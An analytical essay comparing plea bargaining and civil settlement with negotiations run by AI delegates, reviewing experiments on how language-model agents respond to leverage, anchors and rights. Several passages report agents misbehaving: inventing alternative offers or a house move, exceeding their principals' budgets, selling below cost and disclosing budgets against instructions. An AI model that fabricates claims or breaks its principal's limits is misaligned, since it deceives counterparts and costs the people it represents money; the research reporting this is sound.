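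In *Plea Bargaining as Disaster*, Schulhofer (1992) argues for abolishing plea bargaining. He thinks the flaw that worries Scott and Stuntz hardly exists outside their model, and that they neglect worse ones. Among these are agency failures, which arise because the people who make the deal don't bear its consequences. A prosecutor may want a quick conviction more than the public does, and Alschuler (1974), in *The Defense Attorney's Role in Plea Bargaining*, warned that the system tempts defence lawyers to disregard their clients' interests. An extra option helps a defendant much less if the person advising her gains from her choosing it.

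The two sides also count harm to innocent people differently. Suppose 100 innocent defendants each face a 20% risk of conviction at trial, with a sentence of 60 months if convicted. If all go to trial, about 20 will be convicted and serve a total of about 1,200 months. If all accept plea deals for 6 months, all 100 will be convicted but serve a total of 600 months. Schulhofer emphasises the number of wrongful convictions, which is five times higher with pleas. Scott and Stuntz reply that it is better to spread unjust punishment thinly than to concentrate it on a few people.

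Trials give more defendants what they are entitled to, even though pleas give defendants higher expected welfare. Of the 100 defendants who go to trial, 80 get the acquittal they have a right to, while none of those who plead do. Evidence that defendants prefer their deals to a trial therefore does not show that the deals respect their rights.

It is also uncertain what would replace the deals. Scott and Stuntz expect that if courts had to hold many more trials, the trials would be shorter and less careful, while Schulhofer thinks simpler trials need not produce more errors. Alaska banned plea bargaining in 1975. According to *Plea Bargaining's Uncertainty Problem*, defendants kept pleading guilty at almost the same rate without concessions, and sentences became harsher.

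### An $88 cheque and a life sentence

Paul Hayes, a Kentucky man with two earlier felony convictions, faced two to ten years in prison for passing a forged cheque for $88.30. The prosecutor offered to recommend five years. If Hayes refused, the prosecutor would seek a new charge under a habitual-criminal law that carried a mandatory life sentence. Hayes refused, lost at trial and received life.

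In *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the sentence by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that Hayes knew the terms, that the evidence supported the heavier charge, and that he was free to refuse. It saw no practical difference between this case and one where the prosecutor brings the heavier charge at the start and offers to drop it.

Justice Blackmun, writing for three of the dissenters, objected that the prosecutor had admitted bringing the new charge only because Hayes insisted on a trial. Justice Powell, dissenting separately, asked whether a prosecutor could reasonably have brought the charge at the outset. Hayes's prosecutor had initially decided against it, and Powell took this as a sign that the prosecutor did not think a life sentence was in the public interest. The baseline in Powell's question is the charge the prosecutor would have chosen if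 nobody had been bargaining.

Scott and Stuntz, who defend plea bargaining in general, side with the critics here. They compare the prosecutor to a petrol station owner who creates part of a driver's predicament by letting the air out of his tyres, and who will refill them only if the driver pays the owner's price for petrol. If Hayes had faced ten years after a trial, the offer of five would have been better than a trial only if his risk of conviction was above 50%. If a life sentence meant serving 25 years, the offer would be better at any risk above 20%.

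The case is also an exception to the argument that removing an option cannot help the weaker party. The prosecutor threatened the habitual-criminal charge to get a guilty plea. If he had been unable to bargain, he would probably have had no reason to bring the charge, and Hayes would have faced at most ten years.

### Fiss and civil disputes

Fiss applied similar criticisms to civil settlements. Besides objecting to unequal resources, he argued that consent often lacks authority, because a lawyer or insurer may agree to a deal that suits them better than it suits the person they represent. A settlement also gives a judge little basis for supervising what happens afterwards. And it may bring peace without justice, for example when a school board and a group of parents end a segregation case on terms that leave the schools segregated.

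Fiss's critics could answer that if a court refused to let the worker settle for $3,500, she would be left with a trial worth $3,000 to her. But Fiss opposed encouraging settlement indiscriminately and did not propose banning it. He thought a judge could partly make up for unequal resources, for example by asking questions that a poor party's lawyer had missed, but parties who bargain have no judge to do this.

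*Three Things To Be Against* (2010), a response to Fiss, describes how enthusiasts for out-of-court agreements use "settlement" almost as a synonym for "deal-making". To them, opposing settlement sounds like opposing autonomy. This appeal to autonomy suits the two motorists in *The Public Value of Settlement* better than a dispute in which one side drafts the agreement, can wait, and knows that the other cannot. Fiss's critics show that settlements can be valuable, which he could accept, but they do not show that a weak party's consent is good evidence of fair terms.

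### How far the comparison reaches

AI-brokered deals differ from plea bargains in several ways that affect which lessons carry over.

#### The source of the bad alternative

The state brings the charge that puts a defendant at risk, and it may also hold her in jail. An employer, by contrast, may have had nothing to do with a worker's medical bills or the slowness of the courts. If an AI mediator recommends $3,500 because the worker is short of cash, nobody has necessarily threatened her, and it would often be wrong to call the deal coerced. But her acceptance is still poor evidence of what she was owed. False guilty pleas show that people may accept a deal they don't deserve when the alternative is bad enough, and this holds no matter who made the alternative bad.

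#### Power to make it worse

Few private parties can worsen the other side's alternative as much as a prosecutor who can turn a possible ten-year sentence into life by filing a new charge, but some can worsen it to a lesser degree. A marketplace could suspend a seller's account during a dispute over fees, and an employer could file a baseless countersuit. The lesson of Hayes's case applies directly here, and we can still ask Powell's question of whether the company would have taken this step if it were not trying to obtain a settlement. Where the stronger side cannot worsen the alternative, the lessons about trial penalties mostly do not apply, though the stronger side may still benefit from delay.

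#### Money and liberty

A civil settlement is easier to justify than a guilty plea from someone who may be innocent. A payment can be scaled to the strength of a disputed claim, so $8,000 is a reasonable settlement of an 80% chance at $10,000, but no prison sentence is a fair compromise for an innocent person. Langbein rejects the analogy between plea bargaining and civil settlement partly because a criminal conviction carries moral condemnation, which he thinks should follow only from a finding of guilt.

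The pressure of waiting also affects settlements in money disputes. A tenant who faces eviction next week may give up a good claim for immediate cash, much as a jailed defendant pleads guilty to go home. But the bail studies don't show how large this effect is in money disputes.

#### Private parties and the state

Some objections to plea bargaining, such as those based on the constitutional right to a jury in criminal cases, do not apply to a refund dispute. This is because a prosecutor is supposed to seek justice and has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while a private company may pursue its own interest and a civil claimant usually needs to show only that her claim is more likely true than not.

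Private bargaining may be safer when people can go elsewhere. Scott and Stuntz note that a grain buyer can try another seller or wait and buy later at the market price, whereas a defendant cannot choose another prosecutor. Competition may protect someone using an AI delegate to buy a bicycle, but it does not help the worker, since only one employer owes her the wages. Like the defendant, she has only the court to limit what the other side can demand, so the lesson about costly trials still applies to her.

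#### One opponent, thousands of disputes

The comparison with plea bargaining is closest when one organisation bargains with many people separately. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2010) note in *The Prisoners' (Plea Bargain) Dilemma* that prosecutors lack the resources to try most of the people they charge. Suppose a prosecutor has 100 defendants, each with a 20% risk of conviction and a 60-month sentence if convicted, but can hold only five trials. If all 100 refused to plead and the prosecutor chose five at random, each would face an expected sentence of 0.6 months (0.05 × 0.2 × 60). Yet each might accept up to 12 months (0.2 × 60) when bargaining alone.

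The prosecutor gets these pleas by making her priorities known. Defendants at the top of her list believe she will try them, so they plead guilty. She can then threaten the next group, and so on down the list. Without plea bargaining, many of these people might not have been prosecuted at all, so the deals did not simply give them an extra option. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar do not claim that abolishing plea bargaining would help, because a state without it might pay for more trials or make them cheaper.

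A company facing 1,000 wage claims could use the same strategy. It may be able to defend only 50 lawsuits, but a worker who bargains alone may fear that hers will be one of them. AI delegates could negotiate with all 1,000 workers at once and make each threat at the moment it becomes believable. Human organisations can do this too, but they need far more staff.

The workers could also share a delegate, which could find the other claimants and carry messages between them. That would remove some of the obstacles that keep defendants from acting together. The delegate would have more trouble keeping the workers united. If the company offered one worker a good deal to leave the group, a delegate loyal to her would have to recommend it, even if that weakened the other 999. Public defenders face the same conflict when they consider a strike against plea bargaining, because they owe loyalty to each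 client, not to defendants as a group.

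## Do AI agents bargain toward rights, fallbacks or something else?

Most AI delegates run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The principal gives the delegate written instructions, called a prompt, that set its goal and limits. Researchers can change one line of the prompt, run the same negotiation a hundred times, and see whether the agreed terms change. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, the terms responded weakly or erratically to bargaining power, and often depended more on the opening figure or on which company had built the model. Very few of these experiments varied what a party had a right to.

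### Leverage described in words

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had AI agents negotiate the sale of a house, with the same model playing buyer and seller. The asking price was $240,000, the seller would take no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. The researchers ran 100 negotiations with each of four small OpenAI models and compared the results with those of people who had negotiated the same sale in an earlier experiment. The median price among people was $230,000, halfway between the two limits. With GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, it was $225,000, the seller's minimum, which gave the buyer the full $10,000 between the limits.

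The researchers then rewrote the prompts to make one side stronger or weaker. A strong seller had a house in high demand and was in no hurry to sell. A weak seller wanted to sell in a recession, "come what may". A strong buyer had several similar houses to choose from, while a weak buyer had small children, an impatient wife and no other leads. The table shows median prices when the other side was in a neutral position and both sides knew the details of the house and recent sales nearby.

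| Scenario | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | $232,500 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $226,300 |
| Weak seller | $232,500 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $235,000 |
| Strong buyer | $230,000 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $235,000 |
| Weak buyer | $233,800 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $233,800 |

Strong sellers got the same price as weak ones with three of the models and $8,700 less with o4-mini, although they should have got more. Weak buyers paid more than strong ones only with GPT-4.1-mini. When the prompts left out the details of the house and the nearby sales, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini settled at $225,000 regardless of which side was stronger.

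Shah and colleagues concluded that the models ignore leverage. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the prompts described desperation without changing anyone's limit. The seller in the recession scenario, for example, was still told to accept nothing below $225,000. Nash's solution, applied to the stated limits, gives $230,000 in every scenario, so an agent could disregard the story without misjudging the fallbacks. In Rubinstein's model, however, urgency should still have affected the split, because an impatient party has less bargaining weight.

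The results are harder to interpret because the buyer's instructions set a target price of $225,000, which was also the seller's minimum. When GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 every time, the agents may have copied the buyer's target, or the seller may have conceded everything above its minimum. Lowering only the seller's minimum, to $215,000, would leave the price at $225,000 in the first case and reduce it to $215,000 in the second.

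### Patience given as a number

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, used figures instead of stories. They ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The seller makes a product for $30 a unit and the buyer resells it for $60, but only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. The two agents have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and both get nothing if they fail. Each agent knows how much value both sides lose per round. A party with a patience of 0.9 loses 10% of a deal's value with each round of delay, while a party with a patience of 0.4 loses 60%.

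Liang and Xu compared the results with the deal that perfectly rational bargainers would reach with the same information. When the seller was patient (0.9) and the buyer was not (0.4), the buyer's share of the gains should have been about 13% by this benchmark, but AI buyers got 40%. With the positions reversed, it should have been about 91%, but they got 71%. The reversal therefore raised the buyer's share by 31 percentage points, about 39% of the predicted 78. All nine models reached deals closer to an even split than the benchmark. In Anbarci and Feltovich's experiments, people who could exchange offers freely responded to fallbacks about 60% as strongly as predicted, though this figure is only loosely comparable with the 39%.

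Liang and Xu compared four factors that might affect the split: patience, demand, who made the first offer and how advanced the model was. Together, these explained only about 15% of the variation between agreements, and patience accounted for 90% of that share. The 90% figure alone would therefore overstate how calculating the agents were.

The buyers' share of the gains also varied widely with the company that made the model. When the same model played both sides, buyers received an average of 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. With Qwen3-Max, they received 91%. The bargaining problems were identical, so neither rights nor fallbacks can explain these gaps. The form of communication also mattered. GPT-5-mini buyers received 42% when the agents could write messages and 51% when they could exchange only numbers.

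Liang and Xu set everyone's fallback at zero and gave nobody a prior claim, so they tested what determines bargaining weight rather than either half of the tracking test. But their results suggest that a weak party could benefit from a delegate that bargains more patiently than the party can really wait, since the delegate's patience is set in its prompt. A worker with overdue rent could instruct her delegate to bargain as if she had all year. This might get her a larger share of the range between $3,000 and $10,000, but it would not raise the $3,000, because a judgment would still take a year. It would also work only if the employer's delegate treated her as that patient. In the experiment, both agents were given both patience figures from the start.

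The older models did not reliably protect even their principals' fallbacks. Liang and Xu told every agent to refuse contracts that would lose money, yet negotiations with GPT-4o-mini ended in a loss for one side 36% of the time. Neither side lost money when each company's most advanced model bargained with a copy of itself. When those models bargained with each other, 3 of 1,440 negotiations ended in a loss for one side, all three with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

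### Opening figures

A bargainer who cares more about price should hold out longer for a better one. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested this with two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiating ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, warranty and colour. The researchers drew each side's priorities at random and ran 100 negotiations in each version of the experiment.

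In the 123 agreements examined for price, the final figure had little to do with how much either side cared about price, but it closely followed the first price either agent proposed. The first finding is more secure because each side's priorities were assigned at random. The agents chose their own opening prices, so whatever led an agent to open high may also have led it to settle high.

The agents made equally poor use of information about each other. In one version, the seller received a ranked list of what the buyer wanted. A competent negotiator would concede what the buyer valued most and charge for it. Instead, the buyer's average score rose from 0.65 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is walking away and 1 is an ideal deal, while the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The agents' written reasoning shows that they usually identified the other side's priorities correctly but gave things away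 without asking for anything in return. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who didn't.

Cosentino and colleagues tried to correct this by requiring each agent to name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. The agreements became no more efficient, and among agents who knew each other's priorities, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%.

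If wage settlements also follow opening figures, the worker will do better when her delegate opens by demanding $10,000 than when the employer's delegate opens by offering $3,500, even though her right and her fallback are the same in both cases. An anchor can also make a settlement look as if it tracks rights. If her delegate always opens by demanding whatever she says she is owed, the settlement will rise with the debt, but it will rise just as much if she exaggerates, as it would under the garment rule.

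### Conceding to get a deal

Some AI agents seem to give more weight to having a deal accepted than to its terms. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour and valued most of the colours differently from the other players, so trades could benefit both sides. The researchers then repeated the same games with two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with a statistical program written for the game.

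In the version with three colours, groups of people achieved 59% of the maximum possible gains and groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62%. People usually asked for about as many chips as they offered. The GPT-4o agents often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and proposed many trades that would have left them worse off. Other GPT-4o agents usually accepted. The specially written program asked for more than it offered and was often refused, yet groups of these agents achieved 74% to 80% of the maximum, depending on the number of colours.

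Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups, so their experiment does not show how much a generous agent would lose to an aggressive one, though they warn that tougher opponents could exploit that generosity. No player had a claim on anyone else's chips, so the game could not test whether rights matter. But an agent that offers to accept less than its fallback would represent the worker poorly, whatever the employer owes her.

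Newer models also reach agreement easily. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgenticPay, a set of 160 negotiation tasks in online shopping, food delivery, ride-hailing and flat rental. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two models with freely downloadable weights. Depending on the model, 0.6% to 8.2% of the negotiations ran out of time. But for every model, fewer than one in ten agreements both came close to the largest possible joint gain and divided it reasonably evenly.

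The standard for an even division was lenient, since a split of about 72% to 28% would pass if the parties achieved the full joint gain. Most agreements failed because the agents missed trades that would have helped both sides, and on average they achieved only 57% to 67% of the possible gain. Other agreements were efficient but lopsided. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the maximum joint gain in 21.2% of its agreements, but only 8.5% of all its agreements were both efficient and reasonably even, so one side took most of the benefit in about 60% of its efficient deals.

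An even split can differ from what each party is entitled to. AgenticPay's main score is highest when the parties split the largest possible gain equally. On the wage claim, an equal split is a payment of $6,500, halfway between the fallbacks, so it would score higher than a payment of the $8,000 merits value.

An agent's manner can also affect the terms. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues held an open competition in which 286 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Liang and Xu put the total at 182,812 negotiations. Agents that came across as warm reached agreement more often and were better at finding joint gains when there were several issues to trade, according to Shah and colleagues. Warmth therefore helps a principal who wants a deal, but it has nothing to do with what either side is owed, and an employer can give its agent a warm manner as easily as a worker can.

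### Believing the other side

A false statement about a fallback can change a settlement as much as a real change in the fallback. In the house sales, o4-mini invented an alternative offer 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people. Suppose the employer's delegate convinces the worker's delegate that a trial would cost the employer $6,000 instead of $10,000. Splitting the range equally would then give the worker $4,500 rather than $6,500.

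Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tests how easily AI agents believe such statements. A Claude model had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the model could have caught the liar by noticing that its reports contradicted the others, but it received no warning that any scout might be unreliable.

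The models chose worse routes the more often the scout lied. Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models, which are smaller, fell to 62%. The newer models were generally better at discounting the lying scout's reports.

This was not a negotiation. Negotiators may be more suspicious of each other than of their own scouts, but they may also have less to check a claim against. The scouts' reports overlapped, whereas the employer's delegate may be the worker's only source on what the employer can afford or what its records show.

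### Experiments that change a right

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) reports experiments on one kind of right, the right to refuse. Three copies of a model represented three groups and voted on a plan. With GPT-4.1 and majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and all 15 made one group worse off. When the vote had to be unanimous, only two offers passed, and both benefited all three groups.

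The veto made a great difference because it protected each group's fallback. Requiring unanimity stopped two groups from imposing a loss on the third, as they could under majority rule. Nothing in the agents' voting suggests that rights as such influenced their votes. In Ali's later games with Qwen3-Next-80B, the agents approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and each representative voted against every offer that would have reduced its own group's points. Agents that considered only their fallbacks would have voted the same way.

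The closest thing to a test of a right without any power behind it is an older study of plea bargaining. In *Smart Agent-Based Modeling*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to play a driver who had hit a pedestrian. If the prosecution could prove speeding, the driver would be convicted and lose his or her licence for 60 months. The chance of conviction was 50%, and the prosecutor offered a 30-month suspension for a guilty plea. The offer equalled the expected penalty at trial, so the standard decision rule gave no reason to prefer either option. The researchers varied only whether the driver knew that he or she had been speeding.

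| Who decided | Accepted when guilty | Accepted when innocent | Accepted when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 44% | 23% | 23% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4 with personas | 98.5% | 19% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4 with personas and three examples | 60% | 13.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-3.5 with personas | 60.5% | 62% | 62.5% |

Each figure for a model comes from 200 simulated defendants. Each defendant had a persona that specified gender, ethnicity, education, occupation and type of place to live, and their attitudes to risk varied. The human figures come from law students who considered a different crime in research by Tor and colleagues, so the comparison is rough.

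Innocent and guilty drivers had the same fallback here, but only the innocent had a right to an acquittal. GPT-4's decisions almost completely tracked whether the driver had this right. GPT-3.5's did not track it at all, although the model could correctly say whether its character was guilty. A language model can therefore respond to a right that has no effect on the fallback, but this does not show that a settlement between two agents would do so, because the model had nobody to bargain with and the offer was fixed.

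GPT-4's tendency to accept offers when guilty and refuse them when innocent was also easy to weaken. When Wu and colleagues added a single worked example to the prompt, about a defendant who was unsure of his guilt and refused an offer, acceptance among guilty defendants fell from 98.5% to 61.5%. In another test, they raised the risk of conviction and lengthened the offered suspension to match. Without personas, GPT-4 accepted the offer as an innocent driver 1.5% of the time when the risk was 50%, and 41.5% of the time when it was 95%.

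The results for unsure defendants may matter most for ordinary disputes. People who did not know whether they were guilty refused offers as often as innocent people did, while GPT-4 accepted nearly every offer, as if it were guilty. Many workers don't know exactly what they are owed, so an AI agent that treated their doubt as a reason to concede would cost them money.

Later simulations have mostly dealt with trials. The survey *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) describes systems that predict judgments, AI lawyers who debate each other, and a simulation of Chinese criminal trials. In *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (2025), the AI prosecutor cited more law than a human prosecutor in one case but asked the defendant leading questions. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) is closer to settlement. In its simulated civil disputes, parties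 who compromised or collaborated reached agreement far more often than those who competed, and extra rounds of bargaining made little difference. These comparisons don't measure how the strength of the parties' legal claims affected the results.

A limited search in December 2026 found no newer simulation of plea offers. It also found no experiment in which AI agents bargain over terms while a legal or moral claim changes and the fallbacks stay fixed. Gächter and Riedl ran such an experiment with 45 pairs of students in 2003, and someone could use the same design with AI agents.

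### Why ignoring leverage is not the same as respecting rights

An agent can ignore the worker's overdue rent for reasons that have nothing to do with what she is owed, so a settlement that stays the same when she becomes more desperate doesn't show that the agent is on her side. The table applies four simple bargaining habits to the wage claim. The last column adds a case in which she demands $12,000 although the employer owes her only $10,000.

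| Where the agents settle | Starting case | Employer owes $12,000, fallbacks fixed | Worker's fallback drops to $1,000 | Worker falsely demands $12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always at $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| At the lowest sum the worker will accept | $3,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| At 60% of the worker's opening demand | $6,000 | $7,200 | $6,000 | $7,200 |
| At the merits value | $8,000 | $9,600 | $8,000 | $8,000 |

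Agents that always settle at $5,000 ignore both her desperation and her right. Agents that settle at her minimum could also seem unaffected by leverage in an experiment like the house sale, where the prompts described a seller's troubles but never changed the minimum. In a real dispute, her troubles do lower her minimum, so she would lose a dollar for every dollar her fallback fell. Agents that follow her opening demand pass both halves of the tracking test as long as she is honest. Only the false demand shows that they are responding to the amount she demands rather than the debt.

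Ignoring leverage can even make a settlement depend less on the law, because in Nash's solution a bigger debt raises the payment only through the threat of a trial. If two agents disregarded that threat and didn't account for the debt in some other way, the worker would get the same payment whether her employer owed her $10,000 or $12,000.

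## What happens when one side has the better AI agent, or the only one?

In most of the experiments with AI agents, both sides used the same model. A real employer may have a better agent than the worker, or the worker may have none. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measured what a better agent is worth in a market where the better agents were assigned at random.

### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees from its San Francisco office for Project Deal, the trial market in which the broken bicycle changed hands. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting the people they represented.

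The researchers ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The participants didn't know how the markets differed or which one was real. The real one was an all-Opus market. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants then met and exchanged the goods.

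The table shows how much difference the better model made.

| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | No, but close |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | No |

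The average price across all four markets was $20.05, so each price effect is about an eighth of that. Participants with Haiku lost money both as sellers and as buyers. For example, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several buyers bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35.

Participants were randomly assigned a model, but which items sold and who bought them were not random. Anthropic acknowledges that the estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding promising trades. Someone selling a ruby can get more money through tougher haggling or by finding a keener buyer. But only one employer owes a worker her unpaid wages, so any part of the advantage that came from finding better buyers would not help her.

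#### Did people notice?

Participants rated the fairness of their deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides and each end of the scale meant unfair to one of them. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. These averages are limited evidence of fairness, because they would also be about 4 if half of the deals had seemed unfair to buyers and the other half to sellers. And if the ends of the scale stood for buyer and seller, a better model's advantage in selling would have cancelled out its advantage in buying.

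A ranking exercise is more informative. Before learning which market was real, participants saw what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets and ranked the results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results. This split could easily happen by chance, but it is also consistent with a modest majority preferring what Opus got them, and 28 people are too few to tell which explanation is right.

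People with the weaker model got worse prices, but the survey did not detect that they minded. They were better placed to notice than most users would be, because they could compare four versions of the same week. A worker who settles through an AI agent sees only one settlement and has no other to compare it with.

The participants were coworkers who had volunteered, and they mostly traded things they could do without. Of the 69, 17 did not finish the survey. More importantly, nobody was entitled to any particular price, so the experiment can't show that anyone with Haiku received less than their due. It does show that the choice of model can change a price when the goods, the people and their instructions stay the same.

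#### Instructions to be tough

Some participants told their agents to be nice to colleagues, while others wanted them to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic accounted for this, the difference was about $1, which could be due to chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay less.

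The agents could follow instructions about style. One haggled over a bicycle as an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, as its participant had asked. But instructions to be aggressive didn't get better prices, so a worker with a weak agent probably can't make up the difference by telling it to be tough.

### What the agent knows about its principal

One participant in Project Deal received a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. His agent had guessed his taste correctly but had no information about what he owned. Another agent invented a recent house move to explain a late reply. Both mistakes were harmless in an office market, but an invented detail about the hours someone worked could damage a wage claim.

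Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel published in September, measured how well agents knew the people they represented. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to trade it for one they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books themselves. In pairwise comparisons of the books, the agent and the employee preferred the same one 61% of the time.

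On average, an agent agreed with its principal on about 27 of the 45 possible pairs of ten books, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. The agents traded well given what they knew, and the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about the participants.

The researchers then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

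A wage dispute may require a delegate to know less about its principal's preferences, since most workers prefer more money to less. But the delegate still needs facts that its principal may not think to mention. If $2,000 of the $10,000 debt is overtime that the worker doesn't know she can claim, a short interview may not bring it up, in which case her delegate will bargain as if the employer owed $8,000. The settlement could then track exactly the debt she described and still fall short of the debt she could prove. A better model might ask about overtime, which is a separate advantage from bargaining well.

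People may also differ in how well they brief an agent. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) calls this skill "machine fluency", finds that it varies a great deal in ways that personal characteristics predict, and warns that it could become a new source of inequality. Anthropic notes that its finding on aggressive instructions is somewhat in tension with this research. The two are compatible if the interview helped people who would have written poor instructions, since Claude asked everyone the questions and the researchers built the prompts from the answers. Aggression is also only one of the things that a principal might specify well or badly.

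### When a weak agent meets a strong one

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested larger gaps between models. They had nine models bargain over electronic devices, vehicles and houses, with every model playing both buyer and seller against every other. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer had instructions not to exceed its budget, and the seller had instructions not to sell below cost.

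To estimate what a weak agent costs its user, the researchers took 39 cases in which every pairing they compared reached a deal. When DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, played both sides, the buyer got 6.1% off the retail price. Against the same seller, GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models got only 3.0% to 5.1% off and paid 1% to 2% more on average. When these three models sold to DeepSeek-R1, the discount rose to 11.3%–17.4%, and they received about 7% to 14% less.

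The seller's profit falls by more than these percentages, because the seller's costs do not fall with the price. Suppose a product costs the seller $80, and a strong agent would sell it for $94. A weak agent that gets 14% less would sell it for about $81, so the profit would drop from $14 to about $1.

A settlement is like a sale in which the worker gives up her claim for a payment. By that analogy she is the seller, and having a weak agent hurt sellers more than buyers in this experiment. But the sellers there were better informed than the buyers, while in a wage dispute the employer usually has the payroll records. We therefore can't use the experiment's percentages to estimate how much a weak agent would cost her.

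#### Limits the agents broke

Some AI agents also accepted deals their principals had ruled out. Qwen2.5-7B went over the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while six of the other seven models did so less than 3% of the time. The same two models also sold below cost more often than the others.

Buyer agents only exceeded budgets that were below the retail price, partly because an agent rarely needs to exceed a budget that covers the full price. Some budgets were below the seller's cost, so no acceptable deal existed and the right move was to walk away. Similarly, if a trial is worth $3,000 to a worker and her employer will pay only $2,000 to settle, her agent should refuse, but an agent that is too eager to close a deal might accept.

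Users with large budgets sometimes overpaid. The seller's agent would ask early on how much the buyer could spend, and some buyers' agents revealed it, although they had been instructed not to unless necessary. The seller's agent then raised its demands toward that figure, sometimes above the retail price, and the buyer's agent accepted. Five of the nine models did not overpay in this way.

Zhu and colleagues also found that the average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller with the most generous budgets than with the tightest. They suggest that agents stop pushing for a lower price once it is within budget. Some of the gap would appear anyway, because any deal within a budget below the retail price includes a discount. But the transcripts of overpaying buyers suggest that an agent can treat its principal's limit as a target. If so, the worker should be careful about telling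 her delegate that she would accept $3,000. She might do better by stating a minimum of $6,000, though she would risk losing an acceptable deal if the employer's delegate held out for less.

All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the oldest and smallest made the worst errors. In Liang and Xu's supply negotiations, each company's most advanced model very rarely agreed to a losing contract. Price differences may outlast these errors. Project Swap found that the choice of model still mattered in September 2026.

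### Who gains when bargaining becomes cheap?

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, a polluter and its neighbours could reach a deal that left both better off, without a regulator. In practice, they have to find each other, agree on terms and enforce them, and these transaction costs are often more than the deal is worth. People who expect AI to help weaker parties usually think it will reduce these costs.

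Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, imagines a personal agent that can use its user's preferences to negotiate with millions of other agents. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He thinks legal work that costs $10,000 today might cost pennies. He compares agents to phones, since a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. He also expects agents to organise people who are now too scattered to act together. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could immediately form a coalition and name a single price.

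Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, describe similar mechanisms more cautiously. Inexpensive AI agents would make it worthwhile to attempt negotiations that people now skip because they take too much time. They could also make up for a person's inexperience with a type of deal. A family that buys a house once a decade might face a seller whose real estate agent handles sales every day, but the family's AI agent could draw on millions of earlier transactions. An AI agent could also start early, run many negotiations at once and keep going longer than a person would.

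Eidenmüller, who predicts that large businesses will come out ahead, similarly expects AI to reveal much more about each side's interests and alternatives. If both sides could see the whole settlement range, they could quickly agree on an equal split, which would be an obvious choice. He doubts this will happen, because the two sides will not learn the same amount.

A large company can spread the cost of specialised software over thousands of negotiations, train it on records of its own past deals, and hire people to run it. Someone who negotiates once can do none of this. The company would then know how hard it could push, and would offer only slightly more than the other side's fallback. In the wage example, the worker would get slightly more than $3,000.

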